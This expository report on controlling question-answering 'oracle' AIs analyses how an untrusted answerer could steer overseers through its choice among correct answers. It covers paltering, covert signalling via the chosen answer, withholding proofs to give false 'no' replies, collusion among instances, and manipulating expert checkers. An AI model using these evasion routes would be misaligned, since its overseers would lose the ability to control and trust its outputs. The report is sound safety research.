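# Verification Cost and the Removal of Choice Among an AI's Correct Answers

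## Correct answers, remaining choice and the cost of checking

A question-answering AI receives a question, returns an answer and does nothing else. Writers on AI safety call a very capable one an oracle AI, a name that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. The design is attractive because a system without hands, money or network access can do little by itself, and people can read its answer before they act on it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews methods for controlling such a system and concludes that even this narrow approach is hard to make safe. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains that this is because the system still affects the world through its answers, however well it is confined.

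Much of that early work concerns an oracle that lies, or that talks its keepers into releasing it. Even a system that never says anything false poses a narrower problem, because many questions have more than one correct answer, and whoever picks among them has some influence over what the reader does next. In this report, the answerer is the system that produces the answers, and the overseer is the person or trusted program that poses the question, checks the answers and decides which one to release. The aim is to use the answerer's knowledge without trusting it to choose among correct answers.

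### Steering with true statements

A customer asks an AI assistant about an investment fund. The assistant truthfully replies that the fund has historically shown strong returns, but leaves out the high risks. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly, made paltering more frequent and more harmful in the small open models tested. Nobody had trained the models to palter; the training rewarded user satisfaction. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, puts technically true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis in their own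 category, separate from fabrication and omission. The fund example doesn't fit neatly into either that category or omission, because the omission makes the true statement misleading.

Wording alone can change a decision. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, ran two randomised studies with 529 participants in total, one on instant coffee and one on hotel bookings. A recommender program matched products to each participant's stated preferences, and a language model wrote an explanation for each product. Participants chose sustainable products about as often when the explanation plainly stated the sustainability facts as when it left sustainability out. The share of sustainable choices rose to 69% when the model framed the same facts to bring out their appeal, and to 67% when it appealed to what other customers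 do. The framed version comes close to the case at issue because it changes the wording but keeps the underlying facts. The appeal to other customers is weaker evidence here because it may add a claim of its own.

The order in which people see information also affects their judgement. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four Amazon products, each followed by either an AI summary of the customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and then by the other. The source that came first anchored people's judgement, and only the reviews could displace an existing anchor. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The experimenters had rewritten real summaries to reverse their meaning, for example by turning praise for a camera's autofocus into a complaint, so the study did not test only true statements.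 The effect of order still carries over to correct answers, and an answerer can choose the order of any list or report.

Forecasts give an answerer a different kind of choice, because publishing a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Koen Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that an oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing may well choose words that make its answer self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention a stock that rises because the oracle named it. If investors follow the oracle closely enough, any of several stocks would rise if named, so each would be a correct answer and the oracle would in effect decide which company gets the money.

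Their own response to this problem, the counterfactual oracle, removes the system's motive to influence readers. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, an automatic scorer marks the answer and no person ever reads it. The system earns reward only on those occasions, so it gains nothing from an answer's effect on readers. The design depends on building a system that cares only about that reward, and on asking questions whose answers the scorer can check against later events. The system can still choose among correct answers.

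### Measuring the choice that remains

Computer scientists have a standard way of writing down a question with several answers. *Reproducibility and Pseudo-Determinism in Log-Space* (2018) defines a search problem as a relation R consisting of pairs (x, y), where the task is to find, for a given x, some y such that (x, y) is in R. Read x as the question and y as an answer that meets its stated requirement. The correct set for x is then

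C(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ R }.

The relation does not rank the answers in this set. An answer only has to meet the stated requirement to belong, so two answers in the set can differ in ways that matter a great deal to the overseer.

If an overseer would accept any of N different answers, the answerer has log₂ N bits of remaining choice. For example, the request "name a prime number between 10 and 40" has eight correct answers (11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29, 31 and 37), which leaves the answerer log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it had agreed on a code with an accomplice beforehand, it could use its choice of prime to send any one of eight messages, and a reader who checked the answer would find nothing wrong.

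Longer answers leave far more choice. Suppose the answer is a page of medical advice with 20 places where either of two forms would do, such as putting benefits before or after risks, or writing "one in ten" or "10%". If the 20 choices are independent, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally correct versions of the page, and the remaining choice is 20 bits. The logarithm is convenient because it lets us add the bits from each choice instead of multiplying the numbers of options. A style rule that settled 15 of the 20 choices would leave 5 bits, or 32 versions.

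Bits measure how much choice an AI has among correct answers, not how much harm that choice can do. Twenty bits of choice over where to put commas may be of no use to anyone, while a single bit can decide whether a patient agrees to an operation. Even when the AI has no choice left, its answer is unsafe if the only correct answer is dangerous.

The count is also of the answers that the overseer would accept, which need not be the correct ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. Suppose that exactly one of them is correct. An overseer who can recognise it leaves the answerer no choice, while one who cannot tell and accepts any answer leaves the full 10 bits, with 1,023 of the acceptable answers being wrong. A false acceptance occurs when a check passes an incorrect answer, and each one the answerer can foresee widens its choice.

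### Three remedies

The crudest precaution is to limit what the system can say. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong considers an oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", but concedes that it could still manipulate people through the content of those replies. Such a limit also rules out proofs and programs, which may run to many thousands of bits. Three other remedies let the answer be as long as necessary and aim to remove the system's choice among correct answers.

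A canonical answer is the single correct answer picked out by a rule stated in advance. For the primes, the rule might be "give the smallest", which makes the answer 11. For mathematical proofs, it might be "give the shortest, and among those the first in alphabetical order", as Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) proposed. In algorithm theory, Gat and Goldwasser introduced a closely related idea, now called pseudo-deterministic algorithms, which use random numbers but return the same output on almost every run. *Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* (2017) describes that output as a canonical solution s(x), one particular y for each x, whereas an ordinary randomised search may return any valid solution. If the answerer follows the rule, its remaining choice is zero. However, the overseer has to fix the rule without the answerer's help, because the choice of rule determines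 the answer.

Random selection allows several correct answers but leaves the choice among them to chance. The overseer numbers the eight primes, rolls an eight-sided die and releases the prime that comes up. The randomness has to come from a source that the answerer can neither control nor predict. The list also has to be complete, because an answerer that supplies it and leaves out 29 has already made part of the choice. Chance can still select a bad answer. If one of the eight correct answers would do damage, the die selects it one time in eight, rather than every time as an answerer bent on damage would.

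An overseer can put the same question to several independent systems and compare their answers. Armstrong suggested this as a defence against lying, because if the oracles differ and cannot communicate, a lie succeeds only when they all choose the same one. The comparison is less informative about how a system chooses among correct answers. Two honest systems that each pick one of the eight primes at random will agree only one time in eight, and they would almost never agree on the page of advice, so disagreement is not evidence of bad faith. The comparison therefore works best when the question has a single correct answer or a canonical rule selects one. It also fails if the systems coordinate. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider splitting a 10-bit answer between two oracles at 5 bits each, and warn that the two could collude on harmless halves that become dangerous when combined.

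### What a check costs

Generation cost is the time, computation or labour needed to produce a correct answer. The overseer's costs come from two checks that are easy to confuse. A correctness check tests whether an answer belongs to the correct set, and a designation check tests whether it is the particular correct answer that the selection rule picks out. Under the rule "give the smallest prime between 10 and 40", the answer 23 passes the correctness check but fails the designation check because 11 is smaller. The designation check can be much harder, since it involves all the correct answers that were not given. However, *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) presents problems where a helper can prove that a solution is the canonical one in far less time than solving takes.

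For many tasks the correctness check costs much less than the work. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this the asymmetry of verification, and sudoku is among his first examples. A solver has to try many candidates against the constraints. A checker only has to confirm that every row, column and box holds each digit once and that the printed clues are still in place. Factoring is a more extreme case. John D. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, while a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying. (That is a judgement about known methods on ordinary computers; nobody has proved that factoring must be hard.)

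These two tasks are of limited use for studying choice because they leave the answerer almost none. A properly made sudoku has exactly one solution. A product of two primes has one pair of factors, so the answerer can choose only which to write first, a single bit that the instruction "smaller one first" removes. Requiring a correct answer therefore removes nearly all choice, and the overseer hardly needs a further remedy. A sudoku with too few clues, however, may have a great many solutions. Checking any one of them is as easy as before, but nobody can tell from a finished grid whether it comes first in numerical order among all the solutions.

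Wei also describes tasks where the asymmetry disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, marking a competition problem is trivial, and a good set of test cases replaces a tedious reading of someone's code. His example of a partial improvement, "name a Dutch soccer player", has many correct answers, and a list of famous players speeds up the check only for those on the list.

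Wei seems too generous in one of his examples, where he says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that the pages load, but not whether the site leaks passwords. Whether the site works depends on the specification, a precise statement of what a program or other output must satisfy, and a quick look checks only part of any reasonable specification. Wei is interested in training, and his verifier's law is that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help, including agreement on what a good solution is and a check that takes seconds. He does not list the number of good solutions a task has, which matters a good deal to an overseer worried about steering.

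A check can take less work than generating the answer, and it can be within the overseer's means, but neither implies the other. The 900-digit sum takes as much work to check as to do, yet any laptop can check it instantly. Conversely, an engineering design might represent a thousand years of one person's work and take ten years to check. Checking would take a hundredth of the work of designing, but an overseer with one engineer and a month to spare still could not do it.

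The answerer can sometimes make checking easier by supplying extra material. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, as Cook points out, but whoever has done it can attach a certificate that others can verify quickly. Armstrong suggests exhaustively testing a random sample of answers, picked only after the oracle has replied, and using the results to estimate how far to trust the others. This way, only a few of the answers need exhaustive checks. But the method tests for false answers, so an answerer that steers only with true ones would pass every time.

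The claim to be tested is that canonical answers, random selection and independent answerers remove an answerer's choice among correct answers only where checking an answer takes less work than producing it. This makes easier checking a necessary condition, but not necessarily a sufficient one. The claim doesn't specify which check it means, or whether the work of checking should be compared with the work of producing the answer or with the overseer's budget. The 900-digit sum is already a problem for the literal claim, because checking the sum takes as much work as computing it, yet the overseer can still make sure of getting the one right total.

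## The argument that removing choice requires a cheap check

In 2010 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* how an overseer might get a proof from a hostile AI without letting it choose the proof. He imagines a genie, far more intelligent than all human scientists combined, that hates its owner and wants to destroy civilisation. The genie is in a bottle and can reach the world only through a filter its owner controls. The owner can destroy the genie or release it into another world, where it cannot affect ours, and the genie cares more about being released than about anything else. The owner can conjure up as many new genies as he likes. The genie represents the answerer, the owner the overseer, and each new genie a fresh instance of the system.

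Christiano limits the scheme to problems where a program can test a proposed solution. His main example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out.

### Extracting a proof bit by bit

Christiano's filter withholds the proof and reports only whether it received a valid one, which is a single bit. It doesn't let valid proofs through because a valid proof can also carry a message, such as a threat that frightens the reader into giving the genie more influence. The timing of a reply could also carry information, so the filter accepts submissions for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports at the end of it.

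Yes-or-no reports are enough to recover a whole proof. The overseer asks one instance for a proof one bit long, then a new instance for a proof two bits long, and so on until the filter reports success. Knowing the length, the overseer then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If the filter reports success, the first bit is 0, and if not, it is 1. The overseer finds the remaining bits the same way, one at a time. The overseer frees every instance that gets a valid proof to the filter and destroys the others.

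Suppose a theorem has exactly three shortest valid proofs, each four bits long: 0110, 1001 and 1100. If every instance does its best, the filter reports failure for lengths 1, 2 and 3 and success for length 4. It then reports success for a proof beginning with 0, failure for one beginning with 00, failure for 010 and success for 0110. These eight questions identify 0110, the canonical answer under Christiano's rule.

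Christiano claimed that the genie would then have no influence over which solution was returned, though he found this hard to state formally. One difficulty is that the procedure returns the shortest proof the system can find, which may not be the shortest that exists. The result would also not be harmless if, to use his example, almost every cure for cancer would wipe out humanity.

He estimated that it would take two questions per bit. A proof a trillion bits long would therefore need two trillion questions, which would take about 38 million years at ten minutes each. A faster method needs only about 80 questions for a proof of that length, or a little over 13 hours. It uses about 40 questions to find the length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, and about 40 more to find how many random constraints will leave only one proof.

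### The false "no"

An instance can make the filter return "yes" only by submitting a valid proof, so a false "yes" is impossible as long as the proof checker has no bugs. But an instance that has found a proof can cause a false "no" by not submitting it. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a reader called apophenia asked how the overseer could tell, and pointed out that such lies would let the AI communicate bits of its own choosing.

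In the small example, if the instance asked for a proof beginning with 0 submits nothing, the search ends at 1001. If the next instance also submits nothing, the search ends at 1100. The system can therefore reach any of three valid proofs, which leaves it log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of choice. Withholding proofs at the length stage gives it more choice, because the search then moves on to longer proofs, and there are usually many more of those.

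Christiano relied on the threat of destruction to prevent this. The overseer cannot distinguish an instance that lied from one that had nothing to submit, so it has to destroy both kinds, which in the honest run above means destroying five of the eight instances. An instance that cares most about its own release will therefore hand over a proof whenever it has one.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, objected that if the incentives made the instances honest, the overseer could simply ask for the shortest proof in plain English. Christiano answered that an overseer can reward or punish only what it can detect. It can detect whether the filter received a valid proof, but not whether a proof is the shortest the system could have found. That seems right, and it is the best reason for asking so many small questions. Nesov's other objection was stronger. He argued that the instances could coordinate,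 and that if they act as one, dividing the question among them gains nothing.

They could do so without exchanging messages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, where the post appeared, pointed to timeless decision theory, his account of how agents that reason alike should choose. Such agents can predict one another's choices and settle on a joint policy, even from inside separate bottles. The commenter jsteinhardt suggested a policy they could all arrive at, which is to produce the alphabetically first proof that contains some harmful message and answer "no" to any question that would lead the search elsewhere. That proof would also be a canonical answer, but the system would have chosen the rule that makes it canonical.

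Some instances give up their release by following the policy, and Christiano at first saw no reason why any of them would accept that. An instance that withholds a proof gets the worst outcome it can get, and nothing the others do later can make up for it. A commenter, jimrandomh, agreed that the reasoning holds for an AI with exactly those preferences. Every instance would rather that all of them were honest than that all of them withheld. But he thought a real AI was very unlikely to have such preferences, since one that expected to take over the world might also expect to undo its punishment. The post had already noted a version of this danger, in which an AI accepts punishment now because it trusts a later AI, whose escape it helped, to reward it many times over. Christiano therefore required an AI that cares above all about whether the reward or the punishment comes first.

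Around 2012 Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, asked him whether he still believed this given *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In that puzzle, an AI that wants only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and therefore that it controls a universe that can yield either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, a second AI that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could yield either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The second AI now asks for control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit, because swapping would have given each a 50% chance of 10²⁰ of what it wants instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. Now that the digit is known, the first AI would only lose by handing over control, but it might do so anyway if it had committed itself beforehand.

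Dai argued that Christiano's instances are in a similar position before they start to search. None of them yet knows whether it will gain or lose from coordinating, so all of them might commit to the joint policy. Readers could resist the analogy on the basis of a line of reasoning that one commenter on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes, in which the paperclip AI, knowing the digit, keeps everything because the staple AI has nothing left to offer. But the same commenter finds it natural that the paperclip AI would bind itself to the swap if it could rewrite itself before learning the digit.

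Christiano replied that he had learned much since writing the post and that the scheme does not work. A note he added to the post explains the flaw. His claim that an instance has nothing to gain by sacrificing itself has the same form as the argument for taking both sums of money in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave a second, smaller sum on the table. The contents are already fixed, so taking both sums seems to cost nothing, yet players who do so end up poorer. Christiano rejected the argument for taking both, so he could not prove that a rational AI would accept his own argument.

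The scheme failed because its safety required a proof that the instances would not coordinate, and no one could supply one, though nobody in the exchange showed that they would coordinate. The failure is in the incentive meant to make every "no" honest. It doesn't affect the checker, so a "yes" is still as reliable as the checker.

### One bit, and what it is good for

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky takes the restriction further through a dialogue between Alice, who keeps proposing safer question-answering systems, and Bob, who keeps finding flaws in them. Alice tries a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and then answers of only a few bits, such as which of two policies would better get the world through the dangers of AI. Bob replies that the system can coordinate with future AIs, so any such answer might steer events towards a hostile AI. Alice finally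 suggests that people choose a theorem in advance and the AI attempts to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. A verifier checks the proof, outputs 0 or 1, and is then destroyed with thermite.

Bob agrees that this might work, but says that the device is now useless because people rarely know exactly which theorem they need. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works on AI safety, most of the effort goes into thinking up theorems, and Bob guesses that such a device would have put the institute's own field ahead by a week or a month. When Alice suggests that the AI could also propose theorems, Bob objects that it could then influence how people design future AI. His standard for usefulness is very high, since the question in the dialogue is whether the device would save the world. He concedes that it would have put some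 fields of mathematics decades ahead.

Others have disputed the verdict. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* sketches a plan to earn at least $100 billion with a question-answering AI and spend it on an international organisation that monitors dangerous AI research and supports bans on it. Its author thinks the plan at least partly applies to an AI that produces only machine-readable proofs, though he calls the plan stupid and in need of improvement.

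In a comment on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a reader points out that the device is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good program for satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. Anyone who can learn that a solution exists can then ask whether one starts with 1 or with 0, and so on until they have recovered the solution. This is the same procedure as Christiano's, and it works only if the AI always tries its best. The reader adds that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble.

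Even for a single theorem, the device can leave the AI one bit of choice. If the theorem has no proof, the output is 0 whatever the AI does, but if the AI has found a proof, it can still produce a 0 by staying silent. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a later proposal built on the same kind of checker, calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. An AI could withhold some answers to lead people to ask different questions, and so guide them towards its own plan. The proposal has two countermeasures. The overseer can run different AIs on problems of different estimated difficulty and look for suspicious failures, which requires good estimates of difficulty. Or the overseer can commit in advance to the next question for every possible reply. This stops the AI from manipulating the overseer's reactions, but only if the overseer can plan the whole inquiry before it begins.

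### The argument in premises

Christiano's scheme and Yudkowsky's device both depend on a program that can check a proof with very little work. The argument that every such remedy needs a cheap check can be set out in four steps and a conclusion:

1. The overseer does not trust the answerer to choose among correct answers.
2. An answerer that the overseer does not trust to choose is one it cannot trust to certify either. The answerer's word that an answer is correct, or is the one the rule designates, counts for nothing.
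3. The overseer must therefore do the checking.
4. If checking costs as much as generating, the overseer could produce the answer alone for the same price.
5. So using the answerer and removing its choice makes sense only where checking costs less than generating.

Inferring that an AI can't be trusted to certify answers because it can't be trusted to choose among them is safe for a genie that hates its owner, but doubtful for milder kinds of distrust. An estate agent who never lies about a house may still show the expensive ones first. A buyer would be wrong to let such an agent draw up the shortlist, but could reasonably take the agent's word on the age of the roof. An AI may be in the same position if training has biased what it mentions without giving it a habit of stating falsehoods. However, an overseer rarely knows which kind of system it has.

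Another doubt is that even if an untrusted answerer's word is worthless, it can supply a proof that does not depend on its word, such as a certificate that a large number is prime. Interactive proofs extend this idea by having a powerful, untrusted prover exchange messages with a weak verifier, which uses random numbers that the prover cannot see. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* points out that such a verifier can confirm any answer that a computer could work out with a limited amount of memory, however long the computation would take. This includes negative answers, such as "no proof of this length begins with 0", which Christiano's filter had to accept without proof. An AI that gave a false "no" would then fail to prove either answer, and the overseer would notice the missing proof. The proposal acknowledges that the protocol might be very hard for the prover to run, and the AI can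 still refuse to take part. The second step of the argument is therefore true of what the answerer claims but not of what it can prove. The argument still holds because the overseer has to check the proof, but it now depends on how hard it is to check an answer with the answerer's help.

The overseer can also have a trusted colleague or an outside laboratory do some of the checking. Someone still has to do the work, but delegating it may be enough for an overseer who is short of time or expertise.

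Most of the problem is in the fourth step, where "generating" could refer to the AI's effort or the overseer's. An AI might take a minute to write a program that its overseer, an engineer, would need a month to write and a day to check. Checking then takes several hundred times as long as generating if the AI writes the program, and about a twentieth as long if the engineer does. Only the engineer's time affects whether the engineer could do without the AI, so "generation cost" in this argument has to mean the effort the overseer would need to generate the answer.

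Even on that reading, equal cost does not imply equal ability. A mathematician may be able to follow a proof in a year but unable to find it in a year, or ever, because finding it takes an idea that extra hours do not reliably produce. The step would follow if we treated her generation cost as infinite, but then "checking costs less than generating" would be true of nearly every question an overseer would want to ask an AI.

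The conclusion also concerns only whether the answerer is worth using, which is weaker than the claim that these remedies work only where checking is easier than answering. An overseer who has to redo the 900-digit sum to check it gains nothing from having asked, but still leaves the answerer no choice.

### The price of many checks

The scheme checks many submissions to obtain one answer, so checking may take far too much work even if each check takes less work than generating an answer. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, jimrandomh counted one question per bit to find the answer's length and another per bit to find its content. An answer 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of ordinary text, would therefore take 2,000 questions. The table gives the total work of checking for two amounts of work per check.

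| Cost of one check | Cost of 2,000 checks |
|---|---|
| One millisecond of computer time | 2 seconds |
| One hour of an expert's time | 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work |

Each check takes only a millisecond, a trivial part of the expense. The ten-minute wait for each reply adds up to two weeks, and running the AI 2,000 times probably costs far more than running the checker. The overseer still could not replace the AI with the checker alone, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, a number with 302 digits, which is too many to try one by one at any speed. The scheme was designed for an overseer who can easily check an answer but cannot search for one.

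At an hour each, the calculation changes. Suppose that the expert could produce the answer alone in 500 hours, or about three months. One check then costs a five-hundredth of the work of generating, which satisfies the condition in the argument with plenty to spare. Yet the scheme takes 2,000 hours of checking and costs four times as much as doing without the AI. In general, if the scheme needs q questions, a check costs v and producing the answer alone would cost the overseer g, it saves work only when

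q × v < g.

For the 1,000-bit answer, a check has to take less than 1/2,000 of the work of generating an answer. This ratio shrinks further as answers get longer. A 3,000-character page is 24,000 bits long and would take 48,000 questions, so at an hour per check, the checks would take 24 working years.

These totals assume that every question requires a check. An instance with no answer to offer may submit nothing, and that question then needs no check. But an untrusted instance can also submit nonsense that looks like an answer, and an expert may need the full hour to recognize it, so the overseer should allow time to check every question.

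Repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, as in Christiano's faster method, finds a length of up to 1,024 bits in 10 questions. This step alone reduces the total from 2,000 questions to about 1,010. The complete faster method would need about 20 questions, and 20 hours of an expert's time is an ordinary expense. How cheap a check has to be therefore depends on both the task and how the overseer selects the answer.

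Using an expert as the checker not only takes time but also exposes the expert to the AI's influence. In Christiano's scheme, the filter is a program, and no person ever sees what the genie submits. An expert who replaces the filter has to read the submissions, and an AI that wants to influence people can tailor each one to that reader. Even if the expert passes on only "yes" or "no", the AI has already had a chance to influence that answer.

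## Canonical answers and the proof that an answer is the designated one

Christiano's scheme needs so many questions because no one proves that an answer is the canonical one. The filter checks only that each submission is a valid proof, and the scheme relies on the order of the questions to single out the canonical answer. The overseer could instead ask the answerer for the canonical answer directly and run a designation check on it. This takes one question, provided the overseer has the resources to run the check.

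The formula (a or b or c) is true when at least one of its three variables is 1. If we write an assignment as three digits, for a, b and c in turn, every assignment except 000 satisfies the formula. That leaves the answerer seven correct answers to choose from, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits of choice. Suppose the rule is "give the satisfying assignment that comes first in numerical order" and the answerer returns 001. The overseer can confirm that 001 satisfies the formula with one evaluation, but must also rule out 000 to confirm that 001 comes first.

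With 100 variables, checking correctness still takes a single evaluation. But if the answer begins with a 1, at least 2⁹⁹ assignments come before it, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 20 trillion years. Some formulas allow a shortcut. If a formula just joins 100 variables with "or", its first satisfying assignment is 99 zeros followed by a 1, and only one assignment comes earlier. But to use the rule in general, an overseer needs a shortcut for every formula.

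### Proving that nothing comes earlier

Complexity theorists classify questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length. One such question is whether a given assignment satisfies a given formula.

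NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this formula have a satisfying assignment?" is in NP because the assignment itself is the certificate. coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that proves unsatisfiability for every unsatisfiable formula. Satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that a computer can quickly translate any other question in NP into it, and unsatisfiability is coNP-complete in the same sense. Most theorists expect P, NP and coNP to be different classes, but nobody has proved it.

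A short construction shows that the designation check is as hard as anything in coNP. Take any formula F with variables x₁ to xₙ, put a new variable b in front of them, and build

G = (b = 0 and F is true) or (b = 1 and x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = 1).

The assignment that sets every variable to 1 always satisfies G, so the correctness check is trivial. That assignment is also last in numerical order, so it is the first satisfying assignment only if it is the only one, which happens exactly when no assignment makes F true. For example, if F is x, then 01 and 11 both satisfy G, and 01 comes first. If F is (x and not x), which nothing satisfies, then only 11 satisfies G. An overseer with a fast designation check could therefore tell whether any formula F is unsatisfiable by building G and checking whether the all-ones assignment is the first to satisfy it.

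The designation check is no harder than that, because an earlier satisfying assignment is a short disproof of a false claim to be first. The check is therefore coNP-complete, and a second answerer could expose a false claim by presenting one such assignment. If the second answerer produces nothing, the overseer learns little, because the answerer may have failed to find an earlier assignment or may have deliberately withheld one.

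### Other rules

In 1996 Hemaspaandra, Naik, Ogihara and Selman showed that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if some rule designated one satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula and a short certificate could always prove which one it was. Their result covers not only numerical order but also any rule chosen to make the designated assignment's status easy to prove.

The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes that starts with P and NP. Each further level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for every". Satisfiability needs only a "there is". "Is there a move that wins against every reply?" needs both, and belongs to the second level if the game ends after the reply and a computer can quickly tell who has won. The hierarchy collapses if the levels above some point add nothing new. Few theorists believe that it does, so a proof that a claim would collapse the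 hierarchy is good evidence against the claim, but not a refutation.

*The Consequences of Eliminating NP Solutions* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2006) explains the argument as a tournament between formulas. Each match between two formulas is a request for an assignment that satisfies at least one of them. Under the supposed rule, this request has one designated answer, and the formula it satisfies wins the match, so an unsatisfiable formula can never win. If the answer satisfies both formulas, the alphabetically earlier one wins.

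Now consider all the satisfiable formulas that are n bits long. Some formula among them loses at least half of its matches. Put it on a list, set aside every formula that beats it, and repeat with those that are left. The field shrinks by at least half each time, so the list ends up with at most n formulas, even though it started from as many as 2ⁿ. Every satisfiable formula of that length is either on the list or beats something on it. A formula that is not on the list and loses to everything on it must therefore be unsatisfiable, and the certificates of its defeats prove it. Anyone who held the right list would have short proofs of unsatisfiability, and that is enough to bring the hierarchy down. (The full proof also has to cope with a false list, which takes some extra work.)

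The argument depends on each match having only one possible result. If a match between two satisfiable formulas could have either result, a satisfiable formula might also lose to every formula on the list, so these defeats would not prove that a formula is unsatisfiable.

Removing a few correct answers is easy by comparison. An overseer who asks for two different satisfying assignments of (a or b or c) and keeps the later one can never end up with 001, because no satisfying assignment comes before it. The other six are still possible, so the remaining choice falls from about 2.8 bits to 2.6. Asking for k + 1 assignments and keeping the last removes exactly the first k. Removing a few makes almost no difference to a formula with 2⁵⁰ satisfying assignments, and the overseer gets no answer if the formula has only k. The overseer wants a method that always leaves exactly one answer, and Faliszewski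 and Hemaspaandra report that such a method would collapse the hierarchy even if it only had to work on questions with at most two answers.

### Proof by conversation

A certificate is a single message. The answerer may be able to prove more if the overseer can question it, as the verifier questions the prover in the interactive proofs mentioned earlier. *Pseudo-deterministic Proofs*, by Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, adapts interactive proofs to canonical answers with two requirements. Canonical completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to output the canonical solution with probability at least 2/3. Canonical soundness means that, whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs either the canonical solution or a failure symbol with probability at least 2/3. Repetition brings both probabilities as close to 1 as desired. This is very nearly what an overseer would want,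 since the prover can give the designated answer or make the attempt fail, but it cannot substitute another correct answer.

If the conversation may be long, every search problem in NP has a proof of this kind, with the alphabetically first solution as the canonical one. The 2017 version of *Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* points to the sum-check protocol as the method, and (a or b or c) is small enough to follow it by hand. Suppose the prover claims that exactly seven assignments satisfy the formula. The verifier replaces the formula by the expression

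1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c),

which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, but which also has a value for other numbers.

1. The prover adds up the expression over all values of b and c and sends the result, 3 + a. The verifier checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 7. It then draws a random number for a, say 5, which gives 8.
2. With a fixed at 5, the prover adds up over c and sends 6 − 4b. The values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 2, which add up to 8 as they should. The verifier draws b = 3, which gives −6.
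3. The prover sends 8c − 7. The values are −7 and 1, which add up to −6. The verifier draws c = 2, which gives 9.
4. The verifier works out the original expression at a = 5, b = 3, c = 2 and gets 9, so it accepts.

A prover that claimed six would have to send a false line in the first step, such as 2 + 2a. Two different lines meet at one point at most, and this one meets the true line at a = 1. Unless the verifier draws that value, the prover has to follow one false line with another until the last step, where the verifier does the calculation itself. In the real protocol, the verifier draws from a very large range of numbers, so a false claim is very unlikely to escape detection. To prove that an assignment is the first satisfying one, the prover uses the same method to show that the number of satisfying assignments before it is zero.

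With 100 variables, this takes about 100 rounds, and the verifier does little work in each. But the direct way to compute the prover's first message is to add up about 2⁹⁹ terms, too many for any machine. An AI might therefore find a satisfying assignment, even the first one, but be unable to prove by this route that it is the first. *Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* lists as an open question whether a prover with limited computing power could give such proofs in general.

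The interactive-proof oracle, a LessWrong proposal mentioned in the last section, builds a question-answering system from such conversations. The AI runs in a box with the verifier program, and only the verifier's conclusion leaves the box. The overseer might ask whether any proof of a given theorem is shorter than 1,000 bits. The true answer is settled before the AI does anything, so the box releases either that one bit or nothing. Repeated questions then yield the length of the shortest proof and its digits, as in Christiano's scheme. Christiano could promise only the shortest proof that the genie could find, but the oracle yields the shortest that exists, because the AI has to prove every "no" as well as every "yes".

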